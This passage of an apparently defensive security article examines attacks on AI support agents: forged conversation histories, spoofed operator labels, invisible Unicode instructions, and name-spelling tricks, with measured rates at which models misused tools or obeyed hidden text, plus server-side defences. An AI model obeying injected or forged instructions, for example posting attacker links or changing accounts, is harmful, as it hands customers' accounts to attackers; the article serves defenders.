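The claim about an open server address is slightly better sourced. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* traces it to users of a Telegram channel called Bugify Vault. They said Meta had removed only the "Get Support" button from the app, and that the server address behind it still accepted messages. Skilled attackers had supposedly moved on to Telegram bots and scripts that contacted Meta AI without the button. The CyberSec Guru's third update makes the same claim about the address, with another image from X.

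Android Authority's summary credits the claim to "some developers", which makes it sound more expert than its source, Telegram users. Those users may have had first-hand knowledge, but Android Authority doesn't report seeing or reproducing a takeover through the open address. It asked Meta whether the hack still worked and had no answer when it published.

If disabling the tool removed the vulnerable code, as Meta told Nebraska, a script could no longer obtain a reset link through it. But both accounts could be partly true. A server address can keep responding after the company has switched off the dangerous function behind it, and a Telegram user who received any reply might have concluded that the attack still worked. Proving that it did would require a dated request from after the shutdown and a reset link that arrived at an address not connected to the account, preferably a test account.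 Meta's list of resets after 31 May would also show whether the attack still worked.

The exact state of the server mattered because Meta had not finished the repair. A spokesperson told Gizmodo (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*) that internal backend checks had failed and that Meta had "addressed the underlying cause". But on 5 June, Meta still listed the authentication check as something to fix. Until it did, users' safety depended on nobody being able to reach the tool by any route, including a script.

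Attackers disagreed about whether the method still worked. Those who said on 2 June that it did were also advertising apparently stolen usernames, according to TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026). TechCrunch saw the claims and the advertisements, but that doesn't establish how or when the sellers got the usernames. The channels that had said a day earlier that the method no longer worked seem more believable, because admitting this meant giving up possible sales.

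Jane Wong's experience is harder to dismiss. According to Android Authority, she reported two more incidents after Meta announced its fix. Someone hacked a secondary account with a four-letter username, even though it had 2FA, and the password on her main account changed again without her knowledge.

Wong can report first-hand what happened to her accounts, but not how it happened. After the first incident, she wrote in a post that Tangermann quotes that she could not tell whether she was seeing an attack or a glitch in Meta's account settings. The second password change might have come from Meta's clean-up, although Meta wrote only that it had told owners to set new passwords. What happened to her secondary account is harder to explain, because the fault Meta described should not have let anyone log in past 2FA. A forced username change could explain it, but so could a stolen session token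 or an unrelated flaw. A timestamped record of changes to the account, including any new username, would narrow down the possible causes.

Attackers probably had more than one way into Instagram that week. The Next Web reported that Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama White House account but disputed that it involved the support-assistant method. This makes it more plausible that some later takeovers were real, but it isn't specific evidence of hidden characters or modified apps.

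### Three explanations for the username changes

If attackers did force username changes as the blog describes, the model may have followed instructions hidden in the message as characters that people can't see but the model can process. Attackers might have needed the altered app because the normal one removed such characters before sending. This would be prompt injection, and Meta could stop it by removing the characters on its server and by refusing any username change without proof of ownership.

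The hidden characters may also have been in the username rather than in an instruction. Suppose an attacker asks the assistant to rename Ana's account but adds an invisible character to her username. The assistant only passes the name along. The software that checks permission searches for an account with exactly that name, finds none, and treats the name as having no owner to protect. The database then ignores the extra character and renames Ana's account. The fix is to normalise the name, which means converting it to one standard form before the check and using that form at every later step. The CyberSec Guru mentions a weakness in "username validation systems", which might refer to something like this, but it doesn't elaborate.

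The altered app may only have reopened a support screen that Instagram had hidden, and the hidden characters may have done nothing. Instagram was apparently testing AI support on only some accounts, as the developer quoted by SoylentNews also wrote. To prevent this kind of access, Meta's server would have to reject requests for a feature that is switched off. It would also need a working check on username changes, because opening a screen should not let anyone rename a stranger's account.

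A tester who owned both accounts could separate these explanations by repeating the attack with one ingredient missing.

| Explanation | Hidden characters removed | Normal app used | What Meta's logs would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed hidden text | Attack fails | Attack works if the app sends the characters | A tool call that follows instructions in the hidden text |
| Check and database read the name differently | Attack fails | Attack works if the app sends the characters | A check on one spelling, then a change to the account with another |
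| Altered app reopened a hidden screen | Attack still works | Attack fails because the screen is missing | A request through a feature that was off for that user |

The hidden-screen explanation requires the fewest new assumptions, since it doesn't need the characters to have any special effect and Meta has admitted to a faulty check elsewhere in its recovery system. Its main problem is that The CyberSec Guru published the claim after the date Meta says it disabled the recovery tool. The swaps may have happened earlier, or attackers may have used another part of the assistant, since Android Authority reported that Meta paused only the recovery tool. A failed test today would not rule out any of the three explanations, because Meta may have changed the software since June. Meta's logs from that week would be much better evidence.

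## What can an attacker do by altering the app or contacting the server directly?

The story about modified Instagram apps remains unconfirmed, but altering an app is an ordinary technique, and it works against any company that relies on the app to enforce its rules. The server can check only the messages it receives. A modified client (an altered app or a script that imitates one) can send the same messages as the official app, as well as messages the official app never would. A user can therefore bypass any limit that exists only in the app.

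MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers servers that rely on the client to protect them. In its example, which could apply to a help desk, a server accepts one command that checks a username and password and another that changes the address on file. The official client sends the change only after the login succeeds, so the server treats anyone who requests a change as logged in. An attacker can remove the login step from their copy of the client and send the change without logging in.

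GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists a milder case from a WordPress plugin that ran a prize game. The plugin relied on the visitor's browser to send the server a number identifying the prize won, so anyone who altered that number could take the most valuable prize every time.

MITRE still sees some use for checks in the client. They give honest users quick feedback, and if the server receives something the official app would have blocked, that is a sign of tampering.

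### What the client supplies

The app a customer uses to reach an AI support agent may send the server much more than the customer's words. It also determines which features the customer can see. Hiding a feature's button doesn't protect the feature if the server doesn't check whether it is turned on for that customer. An attacker can find the server address the button uses in the app's code, or in the network traffic of someone who has the feature, and send requests to it directly.

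The client may also specify which account the conversation is about. Suppose Ana is logged in and her app sends her account number with every message. If the server uses that number to decide whose details the agent can change, Ana can replace it with Ben's. The server should look up the account from her session token instead.

An attacker can falsify location just as easily. Apple's *Mitigate fraud with App Attest and DeviceCheck* describes a game that rewards travel, in which players with a modified app could collect everything without leaving home. A server can also estimate location from the network address without relying on the app, but the Instagram attackers used a VPN to change their address.

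The client may supply the earlier turns of the conversation and the labels showing who wrote each one. This matters most for an AI agent, because the model's actions depend on the conversation.

### A forged approval

A language model doesn't remember a conversation between replies, so every prompt has to include the conversation so far. Some developers store this history in the customer's browser.

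Suppose a library's support agent can extend loans, but the library has told it not to if another reader has reserved the book. Ben asks to keep a novel for another month, and the agent replies that someone is waiting for it.

If Ben's browser stores the conversation and sends the full text to the server with his next message, he can edit the stored copy first. He replaces the refusal with a reply in which the agent says it has checked the reservations and approved the extension, and then he asks it to go ahead. The server passes this version to the model, which has no other record of what it wrote. Because the extension appears to have been approved already, the model may well make the tool call that extends the loan.

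If the server keeps its own copy of the conversation, the browser sends only Ben's new message and a reference number. The server finds its copy, which still contains the refusal, and adds the new message. Ben can write that the agent approved the extension earlier, but the model receives this as Ben's claim, just below a reply that contradicts it. He might still persuade the agent, but he can't forge its replies. The server must also check that the reference number belongs to Ben's session, or he could continue another reader's chat.

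Ben can do more if the server also accepts the browser's labels for who wrote each message. He could add a message labelled as the library's, saying that staff may now ignore reservations. Models are trained to put the operator's instructions first, but this training depends on the labels, so a customer who can use the operator's label gets the same priority.

Even if the server keeps the conversation history, the model can still mistake who wrote what, because a customer can imitate the markers between speakers within a single message. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) describes this method. The server should remove such markers from customers' messages or convert them so that the model reads them as ordinary text.

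Russinovich and Salem (2025), both at Microsoft, identified the same flaw in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*. They trace it to servers that keep no record of the conversation, a design companies chose because it serves large numbers of users efficiently. They used forged histories to get forbidden content out of models, but did not test whether the same method could be used to misuse someone's account. Nearly every model they tried was vulnerable, though they counted a task as a success if any of five attempts worked.

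### How common is the fault?

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 ready-made plugins that add a chatbot to a website. They found these plugins on 10,417 sites in a web archive from August 2024. Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 of the sites, took the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking whether the visitor had altered it. All eight accepted forged assistant replies, and seven also accepted forged operator instructions. The number of exploitable sites is smaller, because only 125 of the 200 sites the researchers checked by hand had a working chatbot.

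The team also tested the fault on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. They asked each chatbot to reveal its operator's instructions, which are normally private. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites. Adding a forged message to the conversation history raised this to 56% when the message was labeled as the operator's and 55% when it was labeled as the assistant's.

Leaked instructions do customers little direct harm, so the team's laboratory tests of tools are more relevant to help desks. The team simulated a sales agent for a water bottle shop. The agent could post staff notifications on Slack, a workplace chat service, and its instructions specified which topics to report and where. The simulated attacker tried to make it post a link of the attacker's choice in a channel the whole company could read.

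Kaya and colleagues tested 11 models, ten times each, with three versions of the operator's instructions. The table combines the three versions.

| Models | Success when the attacker wrote as a customer | Success when the attacker forged an assistant message |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (5 models) | 1% | 25% |
| Anthropic (3 models) | 36% | 88% |
| Google (3 models) | 100% | 99% |
| All 11 | 38% | 62% |

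Forgery helped attackers much more against some models than others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 never misused the tool in 30 attempts when the attacker wrote as a customer, but misused it in all 30 when the attacker forged a message from the assistant. Google's models misused it almost every time even without forgery, which left little room for forgery to increase misuse. Kaya and colleagues report that forged histories made attacks three to eight times as effective, but that range is for tasks such as getting a shop's chatbot to write computer code. For tool misuse, the table shows that forgery made attacks about 1.6 times as effective on average.

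Stricter instructions from the operator didn't reduce misuse of the notification tool. Forged assistant messages succeeded 48% of the time with the loosest instructions and 71% with the strictest. The stricter instructions told the model to stay within its role, which included posting notifications. They did reduce the coding attacks.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones. The plugins mostly serve small businesses. Kaya and colleagues left out larger commercial systems such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they considered generally less prone to these faults, so the study doesn't measure how often a large company's help desk trusts data sent by the browser.

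Even small sites can give a chatbot significant powers, though. By April 2025, 144 chatbots on the most popular plugin had active tools, and 42 of them used custom tools written by the site's developers. The researchers learned this without messaging the chatbots, because the plugin disclosed each chatbot's active tools to every visitor's browser. The descriptions suggested that some custom tools could look up orders or recover passwords. The researchers didn't test these tools because doing so might have changed something on a real site.

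The researchers told the makers of the eight plugins about the forged histories in October 2024. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved message handling to its server. Another maker replied that some customers' workflows relied on editing messages, so it left the fault in place but began logging a warning when it detected a forgery. The other six had not fixed the problem when the study appeared.

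### A server fault that needed no prompt

An attacker who contacts the server directly may not need the model. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe such a case from their work at the consultancy Security Research Labs (SRLabs). They examined a large organisation's AI assistant, which anyone could reach over the internet. The website's code contained the address of the server behind the assistant. This is common, since the browser has to know where to send messages.

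The organisation had left that server in debug mode, a setting for programmers that displays a detailed report whenever something goes wrong. One malformed request, which required no login, produced a report containing the model's instructions and an administrator's username and password.

The researchers used that password to enter the administration panel, where they could read every conversation, open the files that users had uploaded, and change how the agent behaved. The panel also displayed live identity tokens from the organisation's Microsoft login system. One of these tokens gave permission to look up other staff in a directory of millions of accounts, and a sample query returned a full profile.

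The only account of this case comes from a firm that sells security reviews, and it doesn't name the organisation, which has since fixed the faults. The account is plausible, though, because each fault is familiar from ordinary websites. Training the model to resist manipulation would not have stopped the attack, because the researchers didn't need to send the model a message. Rehme and colleagues add that AI assistants tend to accumulate access to documents, calendars and identity systems, which makes an ordinary server fault more damaging.

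### Checks and records on the server

The strongest remedy is a permission check at every server address that can reveal or change something. The server should use its own records to determine who is asking, whether that person may use the feature, and whether the account in the request is theirs. In the library example, the software that extends loans would itself look up the reservation and refuse Ben, whatever the conversation contained. The check has to cover administration panels too, and the public should never receive a debug report.

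MITRE advises developers to manage such trust in one central place, because a company with many routes into its systems can easily forget to include the check on one of them. Meta blamed the Instagram takeovers on a check that failed in one code path.

A company can also protect the conversation history by storing it on the server, but Russinovich and Salem warn that this may be expensive with many users. They suggest that the server sign the history instead, using a secret key to compute a short code from the text. The browser stores the text and the code, and when it sends them back, the server checks that they match. Ben doesn't have the key, so he can't produce a valid code for an approval he invented.

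If the server signs each message separately, Ben can still delete the refusal, or paste in a genuine approval from a chat about a different book. Signing the whole conversation together with its reference number prevents both. Even then, he could send back an older signed copy that ends before the refusal, so the server must at least record which version is the latest.

Protecting the conversation history from tampering is a weaker defense than a permission check because it proves only what each side wrote. The Instagram attackers didn't need to forge a conversation because making a false claim in a genuine one was enough.

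### Attestation, step by step

Attestation is a signed statement from the device platform that a request comes from an unaltered app on a sound device. It gives the server evidence about the client that doesn't rest on the client's word alone. On Android, developers can use Google's Play Integrity service, and Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* recommends it for high-value actions. If a company used it for a change of email address, the process would go roughly like this:

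1. The app prepares the request and computes a digest of it, a short string that would come out differently if anyone altered the request.
2. The app asks Google Play for a verdict and supplies the digest. Google Play returns a protected token that contains the verdict.
3. The app sends the request and the token to the company's server.
4. The server obtains the decrypted verdict, computes the digest again from the request it received, and compares the two. It also checks that the token is recent.
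5. The server reads what the verdict contains about the app and the device, and decides how far to trust the request.

According to Google's *Integrity verdicts*, the app verdict shows whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributed, and the device verdict shows whether the device is a genuine, certified Android device. The device verdict is blank for a rooted phone (one whose owner has removed the system's restrictions) and for an emulator that fails Google's checks. A server that required acceptable verdicts would therefore hinder an altered app running on an emulator, the method described in the Instagram rumour.

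Apple's service, App Attest, starts with a one-time registration. According to Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), the app has the device create a pair of matching keys. The private key stays in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the hardware. The app's server then sends a challenge, a random value it will accept only once. Apple checks the device and returns an attestation that contains the challenge and a fingerprint of the app's identity. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the server then confirms that the certificates come from Apple and that the challenge, the key and the app's identity are as expected. It then stores the public key with the user's record.

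For each sensitive request after that, the server issues a new challenge and the device signs the request with the private key. The server checks the signature against the stored public key. It also checks a counter, which must be higher than in the previous request, so an attacker who records a valid request can't send it again.

An altered app should fail. Apple devices run only signed apps, so someone who changes the app has to sign it again under an identity they control, and the fingerprint then no longer matches.

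Mozilla uses the same sequence of challenge, attestation and signed requests in its code for Firefox on iOS. Elsewhere in that code, Mozilla gives its language-model proxy, a server that passes requests to a model, as an example of where the sequence applies.

### What a valid verdict leaves open

A valid verdict is good evidence that the official app sent the request from a device that passed the platform's checks, and that nobody altered the request on the way. It does not identify the person holding the phone. The account details field in Google's verdict only shows whether the user got the app from Google Play. A thief can install the official Instagram app on an ordinary phone and claim in the chat to be Ana, and the verdict will still be valid. The confirmed Instagram method did not require an altered app, so attestation would probably not have stopped it.

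Attackers can also use valid verdicts from another device. Google warns that attackers commonly generate verdicts on real devices and pass them to bots, and Apple describes how one compromised device can supply them to modified apps on many others. Tying each verdict to a particular request doesn't prevent this if the real device will produce a verdict for any request the bots submit.

Both companies therefore help developers spot unusually busy devices. Google groups devices into levels by how many tokens an app has requested on them in the past hour, and the top level for standard requests starts above 50. Apple gives an approximate count of the keys an app has registered on a device in the past 30 days. These counts can reveal an operation that serves hundreds of bots, but a thief who wants one valuable username might need only a few requests.

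There is little evidence on how much attestation helps. Android Authority quotes Google's claim that apps using Play Integrity see over 80% less unauthorised use than other apps. Developers who adopt it probably take other precautions, so the service may not account for the whole difference. Google advises against using it as the only defence.

Strict enforcement also shuts out honest customers, because rooted and uncertified phones fail the device check. Google tightened the rules for Android 13 and later in May 2025. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains that the standard device verdict now requires hardware-backed proof, a change Google expected to have minimal impact. The same update requires the app to have been installed or updated by Google Play, and Android Enterprise's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes* warns of effects on some phones that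 employers set up. The highest device rating now requires a security update from the past year, so phones whose makers have stopped providing security updates can't receive it.

Developers can accommodate some of these people. Guidance from Germany's interior ministry (BMI) suggests key attestation, a separate Android feature, as a way to support versions of Android without Google Play services.

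The Apple devices that lack App Attest are mostly older Macs. Apple's *DCAppAttestService* documentation lists support from macOS 11, but Apple's 2026 presentation describes App Attest as unavailable on Macs before macOS 27.

During account recovery, a key that Ana's phone registered a year ago would be useful evidence that a request comes from that phone. But the key becomes invalid if she reinstalls the app or restores the phone, and it doesn't transfer to a new phone. If she has lost her phone, its replacement can pass every check and still have no link to her account.

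When attestation fails, Apple advises companies to limit what users can do and watch them more closely rather than block them outright. An AI support agent could still answer these customers' questions while the server blocked privileged actions.

None of this covers a support chat on an ordinary website. Apple lists only its own operating systems for App Attest, and the method is hard to transfer to websites. An app is a fixed package signed by its developer, so the platform can detect changes to it. A website sends its code to the browser on each visit, and browsers let users and their extensions alter that code, so proof that the browser was genuine would not prove that the page was unaltered.

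If a company requires attestation in its app but offers the same agent on its website, an attacker with a script will use the website. The company can reserve privileged actions for the app, but then customers who have only a computer can't perform them. Otherwise, the website's security depends on the server's permission checks.

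## How do hidden characters reach a language model, and can they be removed?

An attacker can usually send hidden characters without a modified app, by pasting them into an ordinary chat window. The characters can also arrive in a text message, or in an email, attachment or order note that an AI support agent reads. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), researchers sent altered messages over SMS and its successor, RCS. The invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact and looked the same on Android and iOS.

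### Why an invisible character still counts as text

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the international standard for text, assigns each character a number called a code point. People write code points as "U+" followed by a number in hexadecimal, a base-16 system that uses A to F as extra digits. The capital letter A, for example, is U+0041. To display a character, a program finds the matching shape in a font and draws it.

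Some code points are invisible on screen. They may control how neighbouring letters join or which direction a line runs. They remain part of the text when someone stores, copies or sends it.

The model in a support chat receives the stored text, not a picture of the screen. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into short pieces called tokens and gives the model a number for each. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) found that ten tokenisers consistently preserved invisible characters. About 22% of these characters added exactly one token to the text, almost the same share as for emoji.

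Tag characters are the clearest example of hidden text that a model can read. They are invisible Unicode copies of the English letters, digits and punctuation. Each copy's code point is the original's plus E0000 in hexadecimal, so the tag form of A (U+0041) is U+E0041. In UTF-8, the most common way of storing text, A is the single byte 41, while its tag form is the four bytes F3 A0 81 81. The tokeniser receives those four bytes even if the screen shows nothing. Because the offset is the same for every letter, a model that has learned the pattern can read a whole hidden sentence.

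According to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024), programs are supposed to display nothing for a tag character, but some display something anyway. One reader of the blog saw a boxed question mark in Chrome and a blank space in Notepad.

### Five kinds of character

All the hidden characters that attackers use also have ordinary uses, so their presence doesn't prove an attack.

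| Kind | Example | Ordinary use | Use in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | U+E0041, the tag form of A | Some regional flags | Spelling out hidden English text |
| Zero-width characters | U+200B, the zero-width space | Controlling line breaks and how letters or emoji join | Splitting a word that a filter looks for, or encoding hidden text |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00 to U+FE0F | Choosing between versions of a character, such as a plain or coloured emoji | Encoding hidden data |
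| Direction controls | U+202E, which makes text run right to left | Arabic, Hebrew and other right-to-left scripts | Displaying text in a different order from the stored one |
| Look-alike letters | U+0430, the Cyrillic "a" | Russian and other languages | Imitating a name, or disguising a word |

Tag characters originally marked the language of a text. They are now used in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, according to *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS. Each flag is a black flag emoji followed by tag letters for the region and a closing tag.

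According to *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025), there are 256 variation selectors, and they are invisible after an ordinary letter. A byte also has 256 possible values. *Sneaky Bits*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, points out that someone can therefore hide any data by matching each selector to a byte value.

Direction controls and look-alike letters mislead differently because they affect visible text. With direction controls, a person reads a line in its displayed order, while the model reads it in its stored order. With a look-alike, a person sees a familiar letter, but the computer stores a different one.

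### Do models follow hidden instructions?

A hidden instruction works only if the model decodes it and then obeys it. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how often both happen. Each of 30 trivia questions contained a hidden instruction to reply with a particular wrong answer. Graves spelled the instruction either in tag characters or in two zero-width characters that stood for the ones and zeros of each letter's binary code. A reply that contained only the hidden answer counted as following the instruction.

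Graves collected 8,308 replies from five models, including some to ordinary questions without hidden text. Each test came in four versions. One gave the model no hint, and the other three used the operator's instructions to tell it that hidden characters were present or explain how to decode them. Graves also ran the tests with and without a tool for running Python code. The table averages all the versions with hidden text.

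| Model | Followed hidden text, no code tool | Followed hidden text, with code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The code tool made such a difference because the models could write a short program to decode the characters. A support agent's tools for resetting passwords and issuing refunds don't help with decoding, so the column without the code tool is closer to a typical help desk. Adding code execution for another purpose would bring the agent's results closer to the higher figures.

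Hints mattered just as much. Without a hint or the code tool, no model followed the hidden text more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, models followed it 0 to 11% of the time, and with both, the most susceptible combinations reached 98 to 100%. At a 1.1% success rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. But success in these tests meant getting a wrong trivia answer, and a model might be more careful about changing an account.

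The models also differed in which hidden characters they could read. With the code tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none of those in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters under the same conditions, but only 48 to 68% of those in zero-width characters. Graves suspects that differences between the models' tokenisers explain this, but did not inspect the tokenisers. Adding a command to ignore all previous instructions made Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 less likely to comply and Claude Sonnet 4 more likely.

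Graves put the hints in the operator's instructions, where a customer can't normally write, but an attacker can put a hint in the visible text instead. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* describes an attack on Amazon's coding assistant that worked more reliably when a short visible request told the assistant to decode the hidden part. In *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), the security company FireTail hid text behind emoji and supplied a decoding rule. This attack worked on Gemini and Grok but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant.

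### Gemini and Google's response

Graves did not test Google's Gemini, which seems to have needed less help to follow hidden instructions. In August 2025, Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* reported that the latest Gemini models often followed instructions in tag characters. The researcher demonstrated this on Jules, a Google coding agent, by hiding instructions in a task description. Jules added an unwanted function to the program, then compiled and ran it. A support agent that reads tickets could encounter the same kind of text. The post gives no success rate and says the method does not always work.

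vict0ni, in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, describes tests that the researcher ran for FireTail using calendar invitations. The calendar displayed the title "Meeting", but Gemini read out extra words saying that attendance was optional. Other hidden text made Gemini report a false organiser and a different meeting link. The victim did not have to accept the invitation, because Gemini read it as soon as it was in the calendar.

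FireTail told Google about this on 18 September 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII Smuggling prompt injection vulnerability*. By 8 October, Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) had reported that Google would not act. FireTail made Google's reply public. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that fixing it would not make users less prone to such attacks.

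That reasoning has some merit for an assistant that only reads a calendar aloud, because anyone can send an invitation with a false organiser in plain text, and some people will believe it. It fails for an agent that can take privileged actions, because the agent may act before anyone can notice the deception. It also seems inconsistent with Google's earlier response, since Embrace The Red reports that Google accepted the underlying weakness as a valid bug in February 2024.

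BeyondMachines lists Grok and DeepSeek as vulnerable too, and says that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude removed the tag characters. Yet Claude models followed tag text in Graves's tests. Hints may explain this, but Graves also used Anthropic's developer interface, where the consumer app's cleaning may not apply. A company that builds its own support agent should test the interface it will use rather than rely on reports about the consumer app.

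### From confusing models to instructing them

Earlier attacks with hidden characters relied on models being unable to read them. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues used invisible characters, look-alikes, direction controls and deletion characters to mislead programs that classify text. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which borrowed the method, explains that these characters were missing from the models' dictionaries, so the tokeniser replaced the affected words with a marker for "unknown" or with the wrong fragments. A moderation program could then miss an abusive message that any person could read.

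Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* recounts that in January 2024 the security researcher Riley Goodside demonstrated hidden instructions in tag characters on ChatGPT. The danger was that the model could read text that people could not.

Hidden characters help an attacker who types his own messages in a help-desk chat only if a filter looks for suspicious words or staff review the conversation. Otherwise he could give the same instruction in plain letters, since no customer is looking over his shoulder. Hidden characters are more useful in material that an innocent person passes on, such as a forwarded email whose hidden text asks the agent to change the sender's contact details. Hidden instructions are therefore a less natural explanation for the unconfirmed Instagram username thefts than a disagreement over the username itself.

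### When two programs read one username differently

If the permission check and the database process the same username differently, the wrong account can be changed even though the model follows its instructions.

Visible letters can cause the same trouble. Unicode includes the long s (U+017F), an old form of the letter s, which some forms of normalisation convert to an ordinary s. Suppose an attacker asks an agent to rename the account "sam" but writes the name with a long s. The permission check looks for that exact spelling, finds no owner and allows the request. The database then normalises the name, finds Sam's account and renames it.

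Besides normalising the name before the check, a company can make the check refuse any name it doesn't find.

When the model writes the name in a tool call, it might leave out an invisible character or replace a Cyrillic letter with the usual Latin one. The server may then receive a different spelling from the one it checked in the customer's message. AWS reports that models and the programming languages around them can interpret the same sequence of characters very differently.

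A company can avoid most of this by converting the name to an internal account number once. The permission check and the database then both use that number, so later differences in spelling don't matter.

Look-alike letters need a different rule, because the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a name are different text. Two customers could hold usernames that staff can't tell apart. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes two lists of look-alike characters that the organisation that maintains Unicode publishes in its Unicode Security Mechanisms report. One covers characters designed to share a shape, and the other covers characters that people commonly confuse. A company can use the lists to refuse a new username that resembles an existing one. It should not use them to treat the two names as one account, since that would give one customer's account to the other.

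### A cleaning procedure

The server should clean text in a fixed order:

1. **Decode it.** Convert the incoming bytes to characters, along with any web codes that a later program would convert, and reject malformed data.
2. **Normalise it.** Convert equivalent spellings to one standard form.
3. **Remove or reject what the field does not need.** A username may need only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, while a chat message needs far more.
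4. **Check again after each change.** Decoding, normalising and deleting can all produce characters that an earlier check would have caught.
5. **Use the same cleaned value for checking and for acting.** If the permission check approves one spelling, the tool call must not carry another.

Unicode defines several standard forms for normalisation. One, NFC, gives an accented letter the same code point whether someone typed it as one character or as a letter plus a separate accent. Another, NFKC, also replaces some characters that differ only in style. *Stringalign* (2026) gives the example of a Gothic-style T, which NFKC turns into an ordinary T and NFC leaves unchanged.

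NFKC normalisation does not remove tag characters. It replaces a character only where Unicode lists an equivalent, and a tag letter has none, even though it corresponds to an ordinary letter. Zero-width characters, variation selectors and direction controls also have no equivalents, so they remain too. A developer who relies on NFKC to clean a message may therefore leave every hidden word in place. NFKC also does not merge Latin and Cyrillic look-alikes.

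For this reason, *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a project on detecting AI-written text, removes invisible characters in a separate step after normalising. It deletes all characters in Unicode's format category, which includes tags, direction controls and most zero-width characters. Variation selectors belong to another category, so a filter that deletes only format characters will miss them.

AWS gives an example of why the server has to check again. Java stores each tag character in two halves, and an attacker can place a complete tag character between the halves of another. A filter that goes through the text once deletes the complete character, which joins the two halves into a new tag character. AWS's remedy is to remove stray halves as well and to repeat the cleaning until nothing changes.

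Cleaning works well on the characters it covers. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested it on AI-text detectors. After zero-width characters were added to the documents, one detector wrongly flagged 98.5% of human-written texts, and cleaning reduced that to 1%. Cleaning also restored 97% of the altered documents exactly, and the rest differed only because NFKC had changed characters that were in the originals. It reversed look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, so a letter missing from such a table would get through.

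Cleaning the customer's message is necessary but not enough, because records and attachments also enter the prompt. Embrace The Red notes that models can produce tag characters as well as read them. The server should therefore clean retrieved text before the model reads it and check the values in each tool call before acting on them.

Web pages can also use styling to hide ordinary letters, for example by placing them off the screen. Unicode cleaning does not remove this text. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) recommends removing the hidden parts of the page as well, and reports that cleaning both the page code and the characters made models follow planted instructions less often. This cleaning may also make a search miss some relevant material.

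### What cleaning can damage

The simplest filter deletes every invisible character, but it also damages honest customers' text. Without tag characters, the flags of England, Scotland and Wales become plain black flags. AWS considers this a small loss for most businesses. Graves points out that deleting zero-width joiners does more harm, because Indic scripts use them to shape letters and many emoji use them to combine several smaller ones. Removing variation selectors can change how an emoji looks.

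AWS's Java example also removes more than AWS intended. It tests for stray halves by checking only the last four hexadecimal digits of each code point, so it deletes any character whose last four digits match those of a stray half. These include some rare Chinese characters and all the symbols of SignWriting, a script for sign languages. Few customers would notice, but the agent might no longer be able to find the account of a customer whose name contains one of these characters.

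Normalisation can also change meaning. NFKC turns "10 m²" into "10 m2", which could confuse an order for flooring. The full procedure in *DeBERTa-ConPara* also strips accents and replaces look-alike letters. That may suit a program that only labels text as human- or AI-written, but a help desk that used it would turn "José" into "Jose" and garble messages in Russian.

A company can limit the damage by setting different rules for each field. In usernames, it can reject any character outside a short list and ask the customer to type the name again. Rejecting the character is safer than silently deleting it, because deletion can turn one person's username into another's. Email addresses need their own rules, since mail systems can differ in which addresses they treat as the same.

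The server can check chat messages for patterns that ordinary writing doesn't need. Tag characters should appear only after an emoji, according to *Ascii Smuggling*, part of the documentation for garak, a tool that tests language models. A filter could keep them in the three flags and remove them everywhere else. Graves's zero-width code used eight characters for every hidden letter, so even a short instruction made a run of dozens. An Indic word or a family emoji needs only a few joiners, placed between visible characters. A filter that allows a few joiners between visible characters will keep more legitimate text, but an attacker who spreads the hidden characters out may get past it.

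AWS also offers a service that can block messages containing tag characters instead of removing the characters. AWS warns companies to test for false alarms first, and a message with the Scottish flag emoji might well trigger one because the emoji contains tag characters.

Whichever method a company chooses, it should record what it removes. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends logging the differences between the original and cleaned text, and requiring approval when risky characters appear near code or a database query. For a help desk, the log should show each hidden character by its code point. Otherwise, staff investigating a stolen account will see the same harmless-looking message that appeared on the customer's screen.

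## How do support agents mistake an attacker for a customer?

An attacker has little need for hidden text if the agent already takes him for the customer, because he can then make his request openly. Testers have found several ways to cause this mistake. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, presented the widest collection in August 2026 at the hacker conference DEF CON 34. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) describe the methods in *Hacking AI customer service agents* and report earning more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends.

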